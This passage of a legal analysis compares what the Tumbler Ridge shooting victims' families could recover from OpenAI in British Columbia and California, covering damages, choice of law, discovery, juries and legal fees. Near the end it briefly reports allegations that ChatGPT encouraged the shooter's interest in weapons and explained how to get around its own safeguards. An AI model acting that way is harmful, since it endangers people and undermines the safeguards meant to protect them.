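Two years later, the US Supreme Court made such awards harder to defend. It held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation will rarely be constitutional, and that when compensation is already substantial, punitive damages may be limited to an equal amount. If a court compared the punitive award only with the property damage, a Tumbler Ridge estate with C$500 of damaged property could expect no more than C$4,500 in punitive damages. A court would more likely consider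 the death as well, because the Supreme Court also lets judges consider the harm that the defendant's conduct was likely to cause. But OpenAI would certainly argue that only the property damage should count.

Juries also cannot punish a company in one person's case for harm it did to others. In the 41 separate suits, each jury would therefore have to base any punitive damages on the harm to the plaintiff in that case.

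Mach's article mentions US punitive awards in the billions, but judges usually cut them. In 2002 a Los Angeles jury ordered the cigarette maker Philip Morris to pay US$28 billion in punitive damages to Betty Bullock, a smoker with lung cancer. The judge reduced that to US$28 million. After an appeal, a second jury awarded US$13.8 million, which a California appeals court upheld in 2011. That was still 16 times her compensatory damages and far more than any individual has received in Canada.

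### Two worked examples

The examples below are invented, and the jury awards in them are guesses. All amounts are in Canadian dollars. Each example assumes that OpenAI loses, no punitive damages are awarded, and the shooter's estate has no money.

They also assume that the court puts 25% of the blame on OpenAI and the rest on the shooter. This split matters a great deal in California because, under Proposition 51, a 1986 ballot measure, a defendant who shares the blame owes the full economic damages but only its own percentage of the noneconomic damages. In a 1991 case, a man attacked by a stranger in a bar recovered only 20% of his noneconomic damages from the bar, because the jury had put most of the blame on the attacker. B.C. has no such rule when the plaintiff did nothing wrong, so OpenAI would owe the whole award there even if it bore only a small part of the blame.

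**The parents of a 12-year-old who was killed** would recover C$15,000 in B.C. if the funeral cost that much, the child would not have supported them financially, and neither parent has a separate claim for psychological injury. In California, if the jury valued the two parents' lost companionship at C$10 million in total, OpenAI would owe a quarter of that, so the parents would recover about C$2.5 million. The C$10 million is somewhat less than the Simpson jury awarded, even before adjusting for inflation.

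Suppose **a 12-year-old survives with a severe brain injury** and needs care costing C$250,000 a year for 50 years, beyond what public health care provides. Courts award a lump sum now for future costs, so they discount it for the interest the money can earn. At the 2% a year that B.C. prescribes for future care, the lump sum is C$7.9 million. If the child would also have earned C$60,000 a year from age 20 to 65 and now can't work, lost earnings add C$1.7 million at B.C.'s 1.5% rate.

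A California court would hear experts on the discount rate, so its figures could differ somewhat, but the example uses the same figures for both places. For pain, suffering and loss of enjoyment of life, the child gets the full C$475,000 in B.C. In California, the example assumes the jury awards C$20 million, of which OpenAI owes C$5 million.

| | Parents, B.C. | Parents, California | Injured child, B.C. | Injured child, California |
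|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funeral | C$15,000 | C$15,000 | – | – |
| Future care | – | – | C$7.9 million | C$7.9 million |
| Lost earnings | – | – | C$1.7 million | C$1.7 million |
| Lost companionship | C$0 | C$2.5 million | – | – |
| Pain and suffering | C$0 | C$0 | C$475,000 | C$5 million |
| **Total** | **C$15,000** | **C$2.5 million** | **C$10.1 million** | **C$14.6 million** |

The parents would recover almost 170 times as much in California as in British Columbia, and the injured child about one and a half times as much. In dollars, the increase would be larger for the child, at about C$4.5 million, than for the parents, at about C$2.5 million.

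The amount the child could receive in California depends heavily on OpenAI's share of the blame. If the jury put it at 5%, OpenAI would owe only C$1 million for pain and suffering, and the California total would be C$10.6 million, barely more than in B.C. Below about 2.4%, the child would receive more in B.C. The parents would receive more in California at any realistic percentage.

If the families also proved that OpenAI aided and abetted the shooting, the reduction would probably not apply. The California Supreme Court held in *B.B. v. County of Los Angeles* (2020) that someone who commits an intentional wrong can't use Proposition 51 to pay less. OpenAI would then owe the parents C$10 million and the child C$29.6 million. The families therefore have a financial reason to plead aiding and abetting, even though it is much harder to prove than negligence.

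Punitive damages would widen the gap for the injured child. In B.C., a punitive award matching the C$1.5 million record would bring the child's total to C$11.6 million. In California, punitive damages equal to the C$14.6 million in compensation would bring the total to C$29.2 million, and punitive damages of nine times the compensation would bring it to C$146 million. Most of what California could add for a badly injured survivor therefore depends on proving that someone senior at OpenAI acted with malice.

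Many of the other plaintiffs fit neither example. McIntyre reports that one of them is Mark Stacey, whose wife was killed at the school. In B.C., a husband can claim the income and household work his wife would have contributed, which can total hundreds of thousands of dollars if she was working. California would add an award for lost companionship, so he would still gain by suing there, but by a much smaller multiple than parents who lost a child.

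The claims of the students and teachers who survived the attack are mainly for psychological harm. Few B.C. awards for such harm come near the C$475,000 cap, so it would rarely limit what they recover. They could still hope for a larger award from a California jury, and for punitive damages, but Proposition 51 would reduce their noneconomic damages too.

### The case for the Canadian rules

The Supreme Court of Canada set the C$100,000 cap in *Andrews*, a quadriplegia case, reasoning that no sum is the right one because nobody can buy or sell what the plaintiff has lost. Justice Brian Dickson called valuing such losses "a philosophical and policy exercise more than a legal or logical one", in a passage reproduced by Alexi, a legal research company. He wrote that money can pay for proper care and that a court should make sure of that first. On this view, non-pecuniary damages are meant to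 buy things that make life more bearable, and a plaintiff whose care is already fully funded needs less money for them.

A conventional limit also makes awards more equal and easier to predict. Without one, two children with the same brain injury could receive very different sums because one jury was more generous. A limit lets lawyers on both sides estimate what a serious case is worth, which helps them settle, and lets insurers set premiums accordingly. In Diane Teno's case, the court cited large US malpractice awards as a warning of what such damages could cost society.

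This equality disadvantages the people with the worst injuries, because the cap reduces only their awards. Someone with a broken leg gets the full amount a judge thinks fair, but someone with catastrophic brain damage may not. The injured child in the example still receives more than C$10 million in B.C., and the cap applies to less than 5% of that.

Canadian awards can also be lower because of public health care. In the United States, an injured person may need damages to pay hospital bills for the rest of their life. In B.C., the public system pays for hospital treatment and doctors, and under a 2008 law the province can recover those costs from whoever caused the injury. This helps explain why plaintiffs in B.C. need less money for medical treatment, but it is a much weaker reason to limit damages for pain.

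Rice suggested to Mach that Canadian courts may also be protecting public money, because taxpayers would fund large awards against public bodies. That concern is sensible when the defendant is a school district, as in Thornton's case, but it has little force when the defendant is a private company with OpenAI's resources.

None of these arguments is a strong defence of the Family Compensation Act. Health care doesn't compensate parents for the death of a child, and they receive no award for future care that would already meet their main needs. Alberta, Saskatchewan and Manitoba set fixed sums for bereavement, which are as predictable as paying nothing and spare parents from having to prove their grief in court.

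Changing the law would probably cost little. CBABC cites an estimate from 1993, when Alberta was considering raising its bereavement payments from C$3,000 to as much as C$40,000. The province's law reform institute expected the change to add no more than C$22 to each vehicle's insurance premium.

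## Would a California court apply California law or British Columbia law?

Even if the cases stay in San Francisco, Judge Corley could apply B.C.'s limits on damages, since judges sometimes apply the law of another state or country. The bereaved parents in the earlier example would then recover C$15,000 in either country.

Federal courts have no general law on injuries and deaths, so they use state law in cases like these. In *Klaxon v. Stentor* (1941), the US Supreme Court held that a federal court must also use the choice-of-law rules of the state where it sits. Otherwise a plaintiff could get a different result by suing in federal court instead of state court in the same state.

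The same rule applies to foreign law. In *Day & Zimmermann v. Challoner* (1975), soldiers and their families sued a Texas arms maker over a shell that had exploded early in Cambodia. The lower courts refused to apply Cambodian law because Cambodia had no stake in the dispute. The Supreme Court told them to apply whichever law a Texas state court would, even if that was Cambodian law. Judge Corley must likewise choose as a California state court would, so the families' decision to sue in federal court rather than state court doesn't affect which law applies.

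### How does a California judge choose?

Until 1967, California courts applied the law of the place of the wrong, which would probably have meant B.C. law here. The California Supreme Court dropped that rule in *Reich v. Purcell*, a case about a collision in Missouri that killed a woman and her son. Missouri capped damages for a death at $25,000, and the two sides agreed that damages for the woman's death would be $55,000 without the cap. But the family lived in Ohio and the other driver in California, and neither state had a cap. The court saw no reason to apply Missouri's cap to people who were only passing through the state.

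California courts now use the governmental-interest test. A state or country has an "interest" in this sense if applying its law to the case would serve the purpose of that law. The judge takes up to three steps:

1. Do the laws differ on the issue? If they don't, there is nothing to choose between.
2. Does each place have a real interest in applying its own law? If only one does, the judge applies that place's law.
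3. If both do, whose interest would suffer more if its law gave way? The judge applies the law of that place.

The last step is not about which law is fairer, so the families can't win it by showing that B.C. treats bereaved parents harshly.

A judge goes through these steps separately for each issue, so different laws can govern different parts of one case. In *Kearney v. Salomon Smith Barney* (2006), the firm's brokers in Georgia had secretly recorded calls with clients in California, which was legal in Georgia. The California Supreme Court applied California law to future calls but did not make the firm pay damages for past ones, because the firm might have relied on Georgia law. In the Tumbler Ridge cases, Judge Corley could similarly use California law to decide whether OpenAI is liable and B.C. law to decide how much it owes.

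### A Mexican limit in a California court

The families' best precedent is the California Supreme Court's *Hurtado v. Superior Court* (1974). Antonio Hurtado, who lived in Zacatecas, Mexico, was visiting California in January 1969 and riding in a car with his cousin Manuel. In Sacramento County, the car hit a pick-up truck that Jack Rexius had parked partly on the road, and Antonio died. His widow and children, who also lived in Zacatecas, sued Manuel and Rexius, both Californians.

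Under Zacatecas law, the family could recover 25 pesos a day for 730 days, and a judge could add up to a third, for a maximum of 24,334 pesos (US$1,946.72). California law set no limit. The trial judge chose California law, the Court of Appeal ordered the judge to apply the Mexican limit, and the Supreme Court unanimously agreed with the trial judge.

The court reasoned that a state limits damages to protect its own residents from excessive financial burdens, not to deny compensation to widows and orphans. Neither defendant lived in Mexico, so Mexico had no interest in having its limit applied. The court also rejected Manuel Hurtado's argument that plaintiffs should never recover more than they could at home.

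California did have an interest, because the prospect of unlimited damages deters people from causing deaths. But the court tied this interest to cases where the defendant lives in California and acted wrongfully there. OpenAI and Altman clearly meet the first condition. The second is less clear, because Antonio Hurtado died on a California road, while the Tumbler Ridge victims died in British Columbia.

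### When the harm happens somewhere else

OpenAI can rely on a more recent decision, the California Supreme Court's *McCann v. Foster Wheeler* (2010). In 1957 Terry McCann, a trainee at an oil refinery in Oklahoma, watched workers insulate a boiler. He moved to California in 1975 and learned 30 years later that he had mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes. He sued Foster Wheeler, the New York company that had designed the boiler. Oklahoma barred such claims ten years after construction ended, but under California law McCann had sued in time.

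The Court of Appeal applied California law, partly because Foster Wheeler wasn't an Oklahoma company and so, as in *Hurtado*, Oklahoma had no local defendant to protect. The California Supreme Court reversed, holding that a state which limits liability to encourage business normally intends the limit to cover the outside companies it hopes to attract. The court said *Hurtado* was different because it involved a car accident between private individuals. It found that both states had an interest, but that a state usually has "the predominant interest" in conduct within its borders, so it applied Oklahoma law.

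Foster Wheeler had designed and built the boiler in New York, but the court said this didn't weaken Oklahoma's interest. OpenAI could make the same argument about B.C.'s interest, since it designed its software in San Francisco and the shooter used it in B.C.

The families can also cite *McCann*. The court wrote that California would have the predominant interest if a company exposed people to a toxic substance through its conduct in California. It also distinguished McCann's case from one in which a company sends a product to another state and the product foreseeably injures a user there.

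The facts of *Hernandez v. Burger* (1980), a California Court of Appeal case, look even better for OpenAI. A car driven by one Californian and owned by another hit Ismael Hernandez, a Mexican, in Baja California. Mexican law limited his damages to US$2,000, and both sides agreed he would have received much more under California law. The court applied the Mexican limit. It found that Mexico might want to protect visiting drivers because Baja California depended on American tourists, and that California had no interest in deterring careless driving in Mexico.

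The Tumbler Ridge victims were also foreigners harmed in their own country, allegedly by the carelessness of Californians. But the driver in *Burger* was careless in Mexico, while the families say OpenAI was careless in San Francisco. If Judge Corley agrees about where the conduct took place, *Burger* will carry much less weight. *Burger* also comes from an intermediate court, and a federal judge has to predict what California's Supreme Court would do.

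### The duty to warn

Under *Hurtado*, the party that wants foreign law must ask for it in time and show that applying it would further the other country's interest. OpenAI would struggle to show that California and British Columbia law differ on a duty to warn, because neither has settled whether a chatbot company must report a dangerous user. If the judge finds no difference, she can apply California law.

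If the laws differ, much depends on where OpenAI's alleged failure happened. The families can point out that the review and the alleged decision to keep quiet took place in California. A rule about what OpenAI's staff and managers had to do regulates conduct at an office in San Francisco. It would also be odd for B.C. to insist on a weaker duty when its own residents were at risk.

OpenAI can respond that the call would have gone to police in B.C., who would have had to act on it under Canadian law. A footnote in *McCann* supports this. McCann had complained that Foster Wheeler never warned him about asbestos, and the court remarked that an effective warning would have had to reach him in Oklahoma. OpenAI can also argue that B.C. has an interest in deciding when companies pass its residents' private conversations to the police.

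The families have the stronger case here. Foster Wheeler's boiler and the danger it posed were in Oklahoma, and the court had no evidence that managers met in New York and decided to keep quiet. The families' negligence claim, by contrast, centers on the alleged decision in San Francisco.

B.C. law is more likely to govern the families' product claim than their claim that OpenAI should have called the police. OpenAI designed ChatGPT in California, but the conversations that allegedly encouraged the shooter took place in B.C. Judge Corley could therefore apply California law to the police claim and B.C. law to the product claim.

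### B.C.'s limits on damages

At least for the bereaved parents, more money depends on which law governs damages than on which law governs the duty to warn. B.C. law, unlike California law, caps non-pecuniary damages and does not compensate relatives for lost companionship. The dispute would therefore be about B.C.'s interest in applying those limits to OpenAI.

Under the reasoning in *Hurtado*, B.C. has no interest in applying its limits on damages here. No defendant is from B.C., and the province gains nothing when an American company pays its residents less. The families can add that these limits apply to drivers and dog owners as much as to companies. The Oklahoma law in *McCann* specifically protected the building industry, and the state plausibly wanted that protection to cover outside firms. It is much less plausible that B.C. limits grieving parents' damages to attract software companies.

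One of several answers open to OpenAI is that it does business in B.C., which matters because of what the California Supreme Court said in *Hurtado* about *Ryan v. Clark Equipment* (1969). In *Ryan*, a man died in Oregon while operating a loader made by a Michigan company. Oregon limited damages for a death to US$20,000 and deducted the US$35,000 his family had already received from his employers, so when the Court of Appeal applied Oregon law, the family could recover nothing more. In *Hurtado*, the Supreme Court criticised part of that reasoning but agreed that Oregon had an interest in protecting a company that did business there. It called *Ryan* a true conflict and did not say whether the result was right.

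*Ryan* resembles the Tumbler Ridge cases more closely than *Hurtado* does. In both, a company in one place made a product, someone died in another place where damages were lower, and the family wanted the higher damages. If Judge Corley follows *Ryan*, B.C. has at least some interest in having its law applied, and she has to go on to the third step.

OpenAI could also argue that B.C.'s rule on companionship defines what its residents can claim for when a relative dies, rather than limiting damages. In *Hurtado*, the court distinguished a state's interest in capping damages to protect defendants from its interest in compensating survivors who live there. The families would reply that awarding nothing for lost companionship has the same effect as capping it at zero.

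The court said in *Hurtado* that "the key step in this process is delineating the issue to be decided". Which law applies could depend on how Judge Corley describes the rule.

One could make a similar argument about the Canadian cap on non-pecuniary damages. One purpose of the cap is to control costs, which fits the idea of protecting local defendants and their insurers. But the other is to give equal awards for similar injuries, which doesn't depend on where the defendant lives, so B.C. could have an interest in treating an injured child in Tumbler Ridge like one in Vancouver.

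OpenAI could also cite *Reich*, where the court wrote that defendants can't reasonably complain about damages under their own state's law when the plaintiffs receive "no more than they would had they been injured at home". That reasoning favours the families in one respect, because OpenAI is from California. But it also helps OpenAI, because the bereaved parents would receive far more under California law than B.C. allows.

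If both places have an interest, the families should still have a slight advantage at the third step. In *Hernandez v. Aeronaves De Mexico, SA* (1984), the federal court that now has the Tumbler Ridge cases considered claims over California residents who had died on a Mexican airline. It noted that California judges defer more to another place's rules on conduct than to its limits on damages. It also doubted that applying California law to the airline would endanger Mexico's economy, and a judgment against OpenAI is even less likely to endanger B.C.'s. But the dead in the airline case were Californians who had bought their tickets through a California travel agency, so California had an interest in compensation that it doesn't have in the Tumbler Ridge cases.

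The families' reasoning could also reduce their award. Ideally for them, the court would combine California's uncapped damages with B.C.'s rule that OpenAI owes the whole award even if the shooter was mostly to blame. In the earlier example, that would raise the parents' award for lost companionship from C$2.5 million to C$10 million. But California's rule, Proposition 51, protects defendants. Because OpenAI is a California defendant, the reasoning in *Hurtado* gives California a strong interest in applying that rule.

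### Punitive damages

The families have a stronger argument for applying California law to punitive damages. California has an obvious interest in punishing a Californian company for a decision its managers made in California. Where the victims lived matters less because punitive damages aren't meant to compensate them. B.C. probably doesn't allow punitive damages for a death, but it's hard to see how the province would be harmed if a San Francisco jury awarded them against a company based there.

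OpenAI could cite the litigation over a DC-10 that crashed in Chicago in 1979, killing 273 people. In 1981, a federal appeals court in Chicago held that Illinois law applied, which ruled out punitive damages, even in cases that families had first filed in California. But the aircraft's maker, McDonnell Douglas, had designed it in California and had its headquarters in Missouri, and those states had opposite rules on punitive damages for a death. The court found neither state's claim strong enough to displace the law of the place of the crash. OpenAI has its headquarters in San Francisco and allegedly made the decision there, so the families' case doesn't involve a similar conflict between two states' laws.

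OpenAI has a better argument about the survival actions in which the estates would seek punitive damages. It could argue that B.C. law should decide which claims survive the death of a B.C. resident. If Judge Corley agreed, the estates could not recover punitive damages even if California law governed everything else. Maya Gebala and the other survivors would be unaffected because they are suing for their own injuries.

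### Does California's Unfair Competition Law reach harm in Canada?

The families' claim under California's business code could also fail because California courts presume that the state's statutes don't cover events outside the state unless legislators clearly intended them to.

In *Sullivan v. Oracle* (2011), the California Supreme Court applied that presumption to the Unfair Competition Law, the code's ban on unlawful and unfair business practices. Instructors from Colorado and Arizona sued the software company Oracle for unpaid overtime. Oracle had decided at its California headquarters that they weren't entitled to any. The court held that the statute didn't cover their work outside California, because the unlawful act was the failure to pay them, not the decision at headquarters.

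OpenAI can likewise present the meeting in San Francisco as a lawful discussion followed by harm somewhere else. The families can answer that the decision not to call the police was itself the wrong. They can also cite *Diamond Multimedia v. Superior Court* (1999), in which the same court let investors outside California use a state securities law against price manipulation inside California. The families probably have the better argument if they limit this claim to what OpenAI's staff and managers did in San Francisco.

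The Unfair Competition Law claim is worth little money in any case, because courts can't award damages under that law, only restitution and orders to change a business practice. Since 2004, private plaintiffs have also had to show that they lost money or property because of the practice. Parents who paid for a funeral might be able to show this, but a student who suffered only psychological harm probably couldn't. For those who qualify, the main benefit would be a court order about how OpenAI handles threats. Such an order would govern what the company does at its own offices, so whether the statute applies abroad should matter less.

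### What have the parties argued so far?

OpenAI has raised B.C. law mainly as a reason to move the cases. In the forum motion, as Weichel quotes it, the company says B.C. courts and jurors are best suited to assess "significant issues of British Columbia law and public policy". It lists local policing, mental-health treatment, firearms regulation and schools. Those subjects have much more to do with what other people and institutions could have done to prevent the shooting than with whether parents can recover for lost companionship.

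According to MLex, OpenAI also says B.C.'s interests outweigh California's interest in claims against companies that "happen to be headquartered in the state". That description resembles *Burger*, where California's only connection to the accident was that the defendants lived there. But it omits the families' main point, that OpenAI allegedly made its decision in California too.

In their 5 November filing, the families address that point by saying that nearly everyone who reviewed the account worked in California. Their other argument, that some of them could recover little more than funeral costs under B.C. law, works only if Judge Corley would apply California's law on damages. If she applied B.C.'s, they would face the same limits in San Francisco.

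Both sides have argued the duty to warn under California law. McIntyre reports that in a filing of 29 October, the widower Mark Stacey relied on a California case about psychotherapists whose patients threaten others. Stacey argued that ChatGPT had played a similar role for the shooter. OpenAI replied on 18 November that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist under California law. OpenAI can still seek B.C. law on damages, because the judge decides each issue separately. But the longer it defends itself under California's duty rules, the harder it will be to argue that B.C.'s should replace them.

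Judge Corley had apparently not ruled on choice of law when McIntyre reported on the motions on 19 November. She has to decide which law governs the duty to warn before she can decide whether the negligence claim can proceed, but she may be able to leave the choice of law on damages until the lawyers have OpenAI's records on who made the decision and where.

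## What do US court procedures give the families?

Even if Judge Corley applied B.C. law to every issue, she would still follow US rules on gathering evidence, juries and legal costs, because courts use their own procedure. The families would keep the advantages of US procedure even if they lost the argument over damages. The biggest is access to OpenAI's records and staff, because the negligence claim concerns a decision made inside the company.

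### Questioning OpenAI's staff

Discovery is the stage before trial in which each side must hand over documents and answer questions under oath. In a deposition, the other side's lawyer asks these questions, usually in an office with no judge present, and a court reporter records the answers.

Rule 30 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets each side take ten depositions without the judge's permission. All the plaintiffs in a case share those ten, according to *Preparing for, taking, and defending depositions*, a guide for lawyers. Each deposition can last up to seven hours on a single day. EDRM's text of *Rule 30* requires the judge to allow more time if the lawyers need it to examine the witness fairly.

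The rules would allow the plaintiffs ten depositions in each of the 41 separate suits, or 410 in total. But Judge Corley is far more likely to have each witness testify once for all the cases and to set a single limit on depositions, probably above ten.

The families could easily use that many. They would want to question the safety staff who read the shooter's chats in June 2025 and allegedly urged managers to call the RCMP, and whoever turned them down. They would also want to question Altman, Lehane and Kwon, to whom the investigators report. For the product claim, they would need to question the people who decided how GPT-4o should respond to violent thoughts. Someone would have to explain what OpenAI tells users whose accounts it closes, and why it didn't notice the shooter's second account.

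Separate testimony matters because these people may disagree. If an investigator testifies that the team recommended calling the police and a manager denies it, a jury may have to decide whom to believe. Their testimony about who approved the decision could also determine whether the families get punitive damages in California.

B.C. allows much less questioning. Under Rule 7-2 of the Government of British Columbia's *Supreme Court Civil Rules* (2009), a plaintiff can ordinarily examine one representative of a company, for up to seven hours. The company nominates someone who knows about the dispute, but the plaintiff can choose another current or former director, officer or employee instead. The families would have to choose carefully, because an investigator could describe the recommendation but might not know why managers rejected it, and a manager might know little about the chats.

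The families could partly get around the limit. Altman is himself a defendant, so they could examine him separately and ask for a representative of each OpenAI company they sued. Different plaintiffs might also get different witnesses. A judgment of the Supreme Court of British Columbia describes a company that let two opponents examine separate representatives. Judges can order further examinations, but the families couldn't count on it. *Examination For Discovery Limited to 7 Hours* describes a 2022 case in which a judge refused a request for four more hours with a witness the lawyers had already questioned for two full days.

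OpenAI would probably resist a deposition of Altman in California too. US judges sometimes excuse senior executives from testifying when other witnesses could give the same information. OpenAI's case for excusing Altman would be weak because the September plaintiffs allege that he personally ratified the decision. In 2021 a magistrate judge of the same court ordered Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, to testify for seven hours in litigation over its App Store.

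Access to testimony from former employees may be the strongest reason to prefer the US rules. People who have left OpenAI may speak more freely, and a US subpoena can require them to give a deposition near home, wherever in the country they live. A B.C. judge can't compel a former employee in California to testify. A California court also can't subpoena witnesses in B.C., as OpenAI pointed out in the forum motion that MLex covered.

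### Getting the documents

In US federal court, each side can ask for any document that is relevant to a claim or defence, as long as the request is proportionate to the case and the document isn't legally privileged. In B.C., Rule 7-1 divides document disclosure into two stages. Each side first lists the documents that could help prove or disprove an important fact, plus any it plans to use at trial. The other side can then demand further documents related to the dispute, and a judge decides if the two can't agree.

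Blakes, writing for companies facing climate lawsuits, called Canadian discovery "far more circumscribed" and presented this as an advantage for defendants. This is clearly true of questioning witnesses, but the difference is smaller for documents. In a B.C. lawsuit, OpenAI would also have to list the shooter's chats and the main internal messages from June 2025.

The US rules would help the families more with records about other users. To test their claim that OpenAI feared setting a precedent, the families would want to know how many other users the safety team had flagged for planning violence and what the company did about them. In B.C., OpenAI would have a better chance of persuading a judge that the request was a fishing expedition.

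In the copyright litigation in New York, OpenAI has already had to hand over far more than the families are likely to request, though their requests concern more sensitive decisions. On 5 January 2026, a federal judge upheld orders requiring the company to produce a sample of 20 million ChatGPT logs with identifying details removed, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). OpenAI normally keeps tens of billions of logs. In March, a magistrate judge ordered it to produce an executive's personal journal, as Schliep reported in *OpenAI Must Produce Chat Logs, Exec Diary In Copyright MDL* (2026).

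US discovery can still be slow when a company objects. The copyright plaintiffs had asked for the logs in July 2025, six months before the January ruling. OpenAI has also asked the B.C. Supreme Court to review an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce documents for an investigation related to the shooting, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). A regulator's powers differ from a plaintiff's, so that dispute is weak evidence of how the families would fare in a B.C. court.

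In either country, OpenAI could withhold confidential legal advice. That could matter a great deal if its lawyers took part in the discussion about calling the police.

### Could the families use US discovery for a case in B.C.?

A plaintiff can get evidence in the United States without suing there. Section 1782 of Title 28 of the US Code lets anyone with an interest in a foreign case ask a federal court to order a person to testify or hand over documents. The request goes to the district where the person "resides or is found", which for OpenAI means the same San Francisco court. The federal rules then apply unless the judge decides otherwise, so the families could in theory sue in B.C. and still take US depositions.

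The judge doesn't have to agree, however. In *Intel v. Advanced Micro Devices* (2004), AMD had complained to the European Commission about its rival Intel and wanted documents that Intel had produced in an American lawsuit. The US Supreme Court held that AMD could ask for them even if European rules wouldn't have let it have them. But it told judges to consider four questions:

- Is the person who has the evidence a party to the foreign case? If so, the foreign court can usually order that person to produce it.
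- What kind of foreign proceeding is it, and would the foreign court welcome the help?
- Is the request an attempt to get around the foreign country's limits on gathering evidence?
- Is the request too intrusive or burdensome?

The case then went back to the Northern District of California, which refused AMD's entire request.

OpenAI and Altman would be parties to a B.C. case, so the first question would count against the families when they asked for the company's documents. The families would have a better case for questioning individual investigators, who wouldn't be parties and whom a B.C. judge couldn't compel to testify. But if the families asked for ten depositions, OpenAI would argue that they were trying to get around Rule 7-2.

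Canadian judges may allow this kind of help. In 2001, an Ontario judge refused to stop plaintiffs in a vitamin price-fixing case from asking a US court for evidence gathered in related American litigation. Section 1782 could therefore help the families get evidence from a few important witnesses. It would also require extra litigation, including a separate application for any former employee living in another US district. A B.C. judge would still decide what evidence to admit at trial.

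### Who would decide the case?

The Seventh Amendment to the US Constitution protects the right to a jury in federal civil suits for damages, for foreigners as well as Americans. The families have asked for juries, so OpenAI can't insist on a trial by a judge alone. The judge would still decide the claim under the Unfair Competition Law, because it doesn't involve damages. She could also end a case before trial if the evidence left nothing for a jury to decide.

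Juries are much rarer in civil cases in B.C. Under Rule 12-6 of the *Supreme Court Civil Rules*, either side can ask for one in most damages cases if it gives notice in time and pays the jury's fees. A jury heard the injury claim in *Lee v. Dawson*, for example. The law firm Blakes told its clients that Canadians can't have a civil jury outside defamation and a few other exceptions, which overstates the limits in B.C.

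The other side can object to a jury trial on the grounds that the issues are too complex, or that they require a long examination of documents or a scientific investigation unsuited to a jury. OpenAI would have a good chance of winning that argument, because the product claim would involve expert evidence about how the company trained GPT-4o and whether a different design would have changed the shooter's behaviour.

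Even if the families got a jury in B.C., it would help them less than a US jury would, because the judge would have to reduce any pain and suffering award above the Canadian cap to that cap, as the judge did in that case.

Juries can also disappoint plaintiffs. Jurors might accept that OpenAI should have called the police but doubt that the call would have prevented the shooting. They could also put almost all the blame on the shooter, which under Proposition 51 would sharply reduce what OpenAI owed for noneconomic losses. A jury usually wouldn't have to explain such findings in writing, as a judge deciding the case alone would.

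The prospect of a jury trial may matter more than the trial itself, because only about one in a hundred federal civil cases goes to trial. OpenAI has to consider how jurors would react to internal messages about whether to report the shooter, and the chance of a very large award gives it a reason to settle.

### Who pays the lawyers?

In the United States, each side normally pays its own lawyers, whoever wins. If the families lost, they would not have to pay OpenAI's lawyers. They might have to pay some of its other, much smaller costs, such as fees for transcripts and copying, but the judge could excuse families with little money.

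In B.C., the loser normally pays part of the winner's legal fees under Rule 14-1. The amount comes from a set scale and is usually well under half of what the winner spent, but the loser also owes reasonable expenses such as experts' fees. A plaintiff who rejects a reasonable settlement offer can owe double costs for the later part of the case. A family that lost a long case involving several AI experts could owe OpenAI hundreds of thousands of dollars. Suing as a class would remove most of that risk, because B.C. generally doesn't make the loser pay in class actions. But the families' losses differ so much that a class action would suit them poorly.

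Under the B.C. rule, OpenAI would have to pay part of the families' legal fees if they won. In California, those fees would normally come out of the damages.

Edelson PC says it takes cases on a full contingency basis, so clients pay a fee only if they recover money. Contingency fees are also legal in B.C., so the families didn't need to go to California to find lawyers who would work without payment up front. The Law Society of British Columbia has long limited the fee to 40% in injury and death cases that don't involve vehicles, unless a court approves more. California has no general limit for cases like these.

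A contingency fee helps only if the likely damages are large enough to pay for the lawyer's work. In the earlier example, the parents of a child who was killed would recover C$15,000 in B.C. A 40% fee would be C$6,000, which might not pay for a single expert report. Few lawyers would take on OpenAI for that amount, and the parents could owe far more than C$15,000 in costs if they lost. In California, a 40% fee on C$2.5 million would be C$1 million, leaving the parents C$1.5 million. B.C.'s limits on damages could therefore prevent these parents from suing, even if OpenAI was clearly at fault.

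The injured child's case would be worth bringing in either B.C. or California. After a 40% fee, the child would keep about C$8.8 million of the award in California and about C$6.1 million in B.C., plus OpenAI's contribution to the legal fees in B.C.

Edelson PC also has business reasons to want the cases in California. Its percentage would be worth more there, and its American lawyers couldn't ordinarily run a case in a B.C. court. A favourable ruling from Judge Corley would help the firm's other suits against AI companies much more than one from a Canadian judge would. The firm's page advertising for clients prominently features the Tumbler Ridge cases and mentions its part in a $1.5 billion copyright settlement with Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude.

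These interests mostly match those of the families, who would also get more money in California. They could differ over a settlement, because a family might prefer a good offer now, while the firm would gain more from a public trial or a ruling it could cite elsewhere. The clients decide whether to settle, and a judge has to approve any settlement for a child such as Maya Gebala.

### The order to unseal the chats

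The plaintiffs' lawyers hadn't read the shooter's chats in April, but by the autumn the plaintiffs knew enough about them to propose specific redactions. OpenAI and Altman wanted the court to keep the chat logs sealed, so that the judge and the parties could see them but the public couldn't.

Judge Corley refused on 3 December to seal the shooter's ChatGPT conversations, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). Americans have a general right to see court records. In *Kamakana v. Honolulu* (2006), the Ninth Circuit held that a party that wants to seal records closely connected to the merits of a case needs "compelling reasons", backed by specific facts, that outweigh the public's interest in seeing the records. Judge Corley found that OpenAI and Altman hadn't met that standard.

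She considered a "blanket" request especially inappropriate because the press had already revealed many of the conversations. The magazine Mother Jones had published two articles about them that autumn, which reported that ChatGPT had encouraged the shooter's interest in weapons and explained how to get around its own safeguards.

OpenAI also relied on B.C. privacy law, but the judge called this a "vague reference". The requests had been pending for more than a month, and nobody in B.C. had claimed a privacy interest. The province itself opposed the sealing.

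OpenAI's argument that sealing would protect the RCMP investigation failed for a similar reason. Publicity can harm an investigation, for example by warning a suspect or influencing witnesses, but the RCMP hadn't asked the court to seal anything.

OpenAI's last argument, which may be the most important for other cases, relied on the Stored Communications Act, a 1986 law that restricts when companies that carry or store people's electronic messages can disclose them. The law is an awkward fit for ChatGPT, whose users write to OpenAI's own software rather than through it to someone else. Judge Corley found that OpenAI hadn't shown that the Act applied to ChatGPT. Faisal (2026) reports in *Judge Orders OpenAI to Release Tumbler Ridge Shooter's ChatGPT Logs* that she reached the same conclusion about the shooter's second account.

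That finding leaves OpenAI free to make a fuller argument in another case. If that argument ever succeeds, it could affect more than sealing. People suing over someone else's use of a chatbot could find it much harder to get the chats, because courts have generally held that the Act contains no exception for subpoenas in civil cases.

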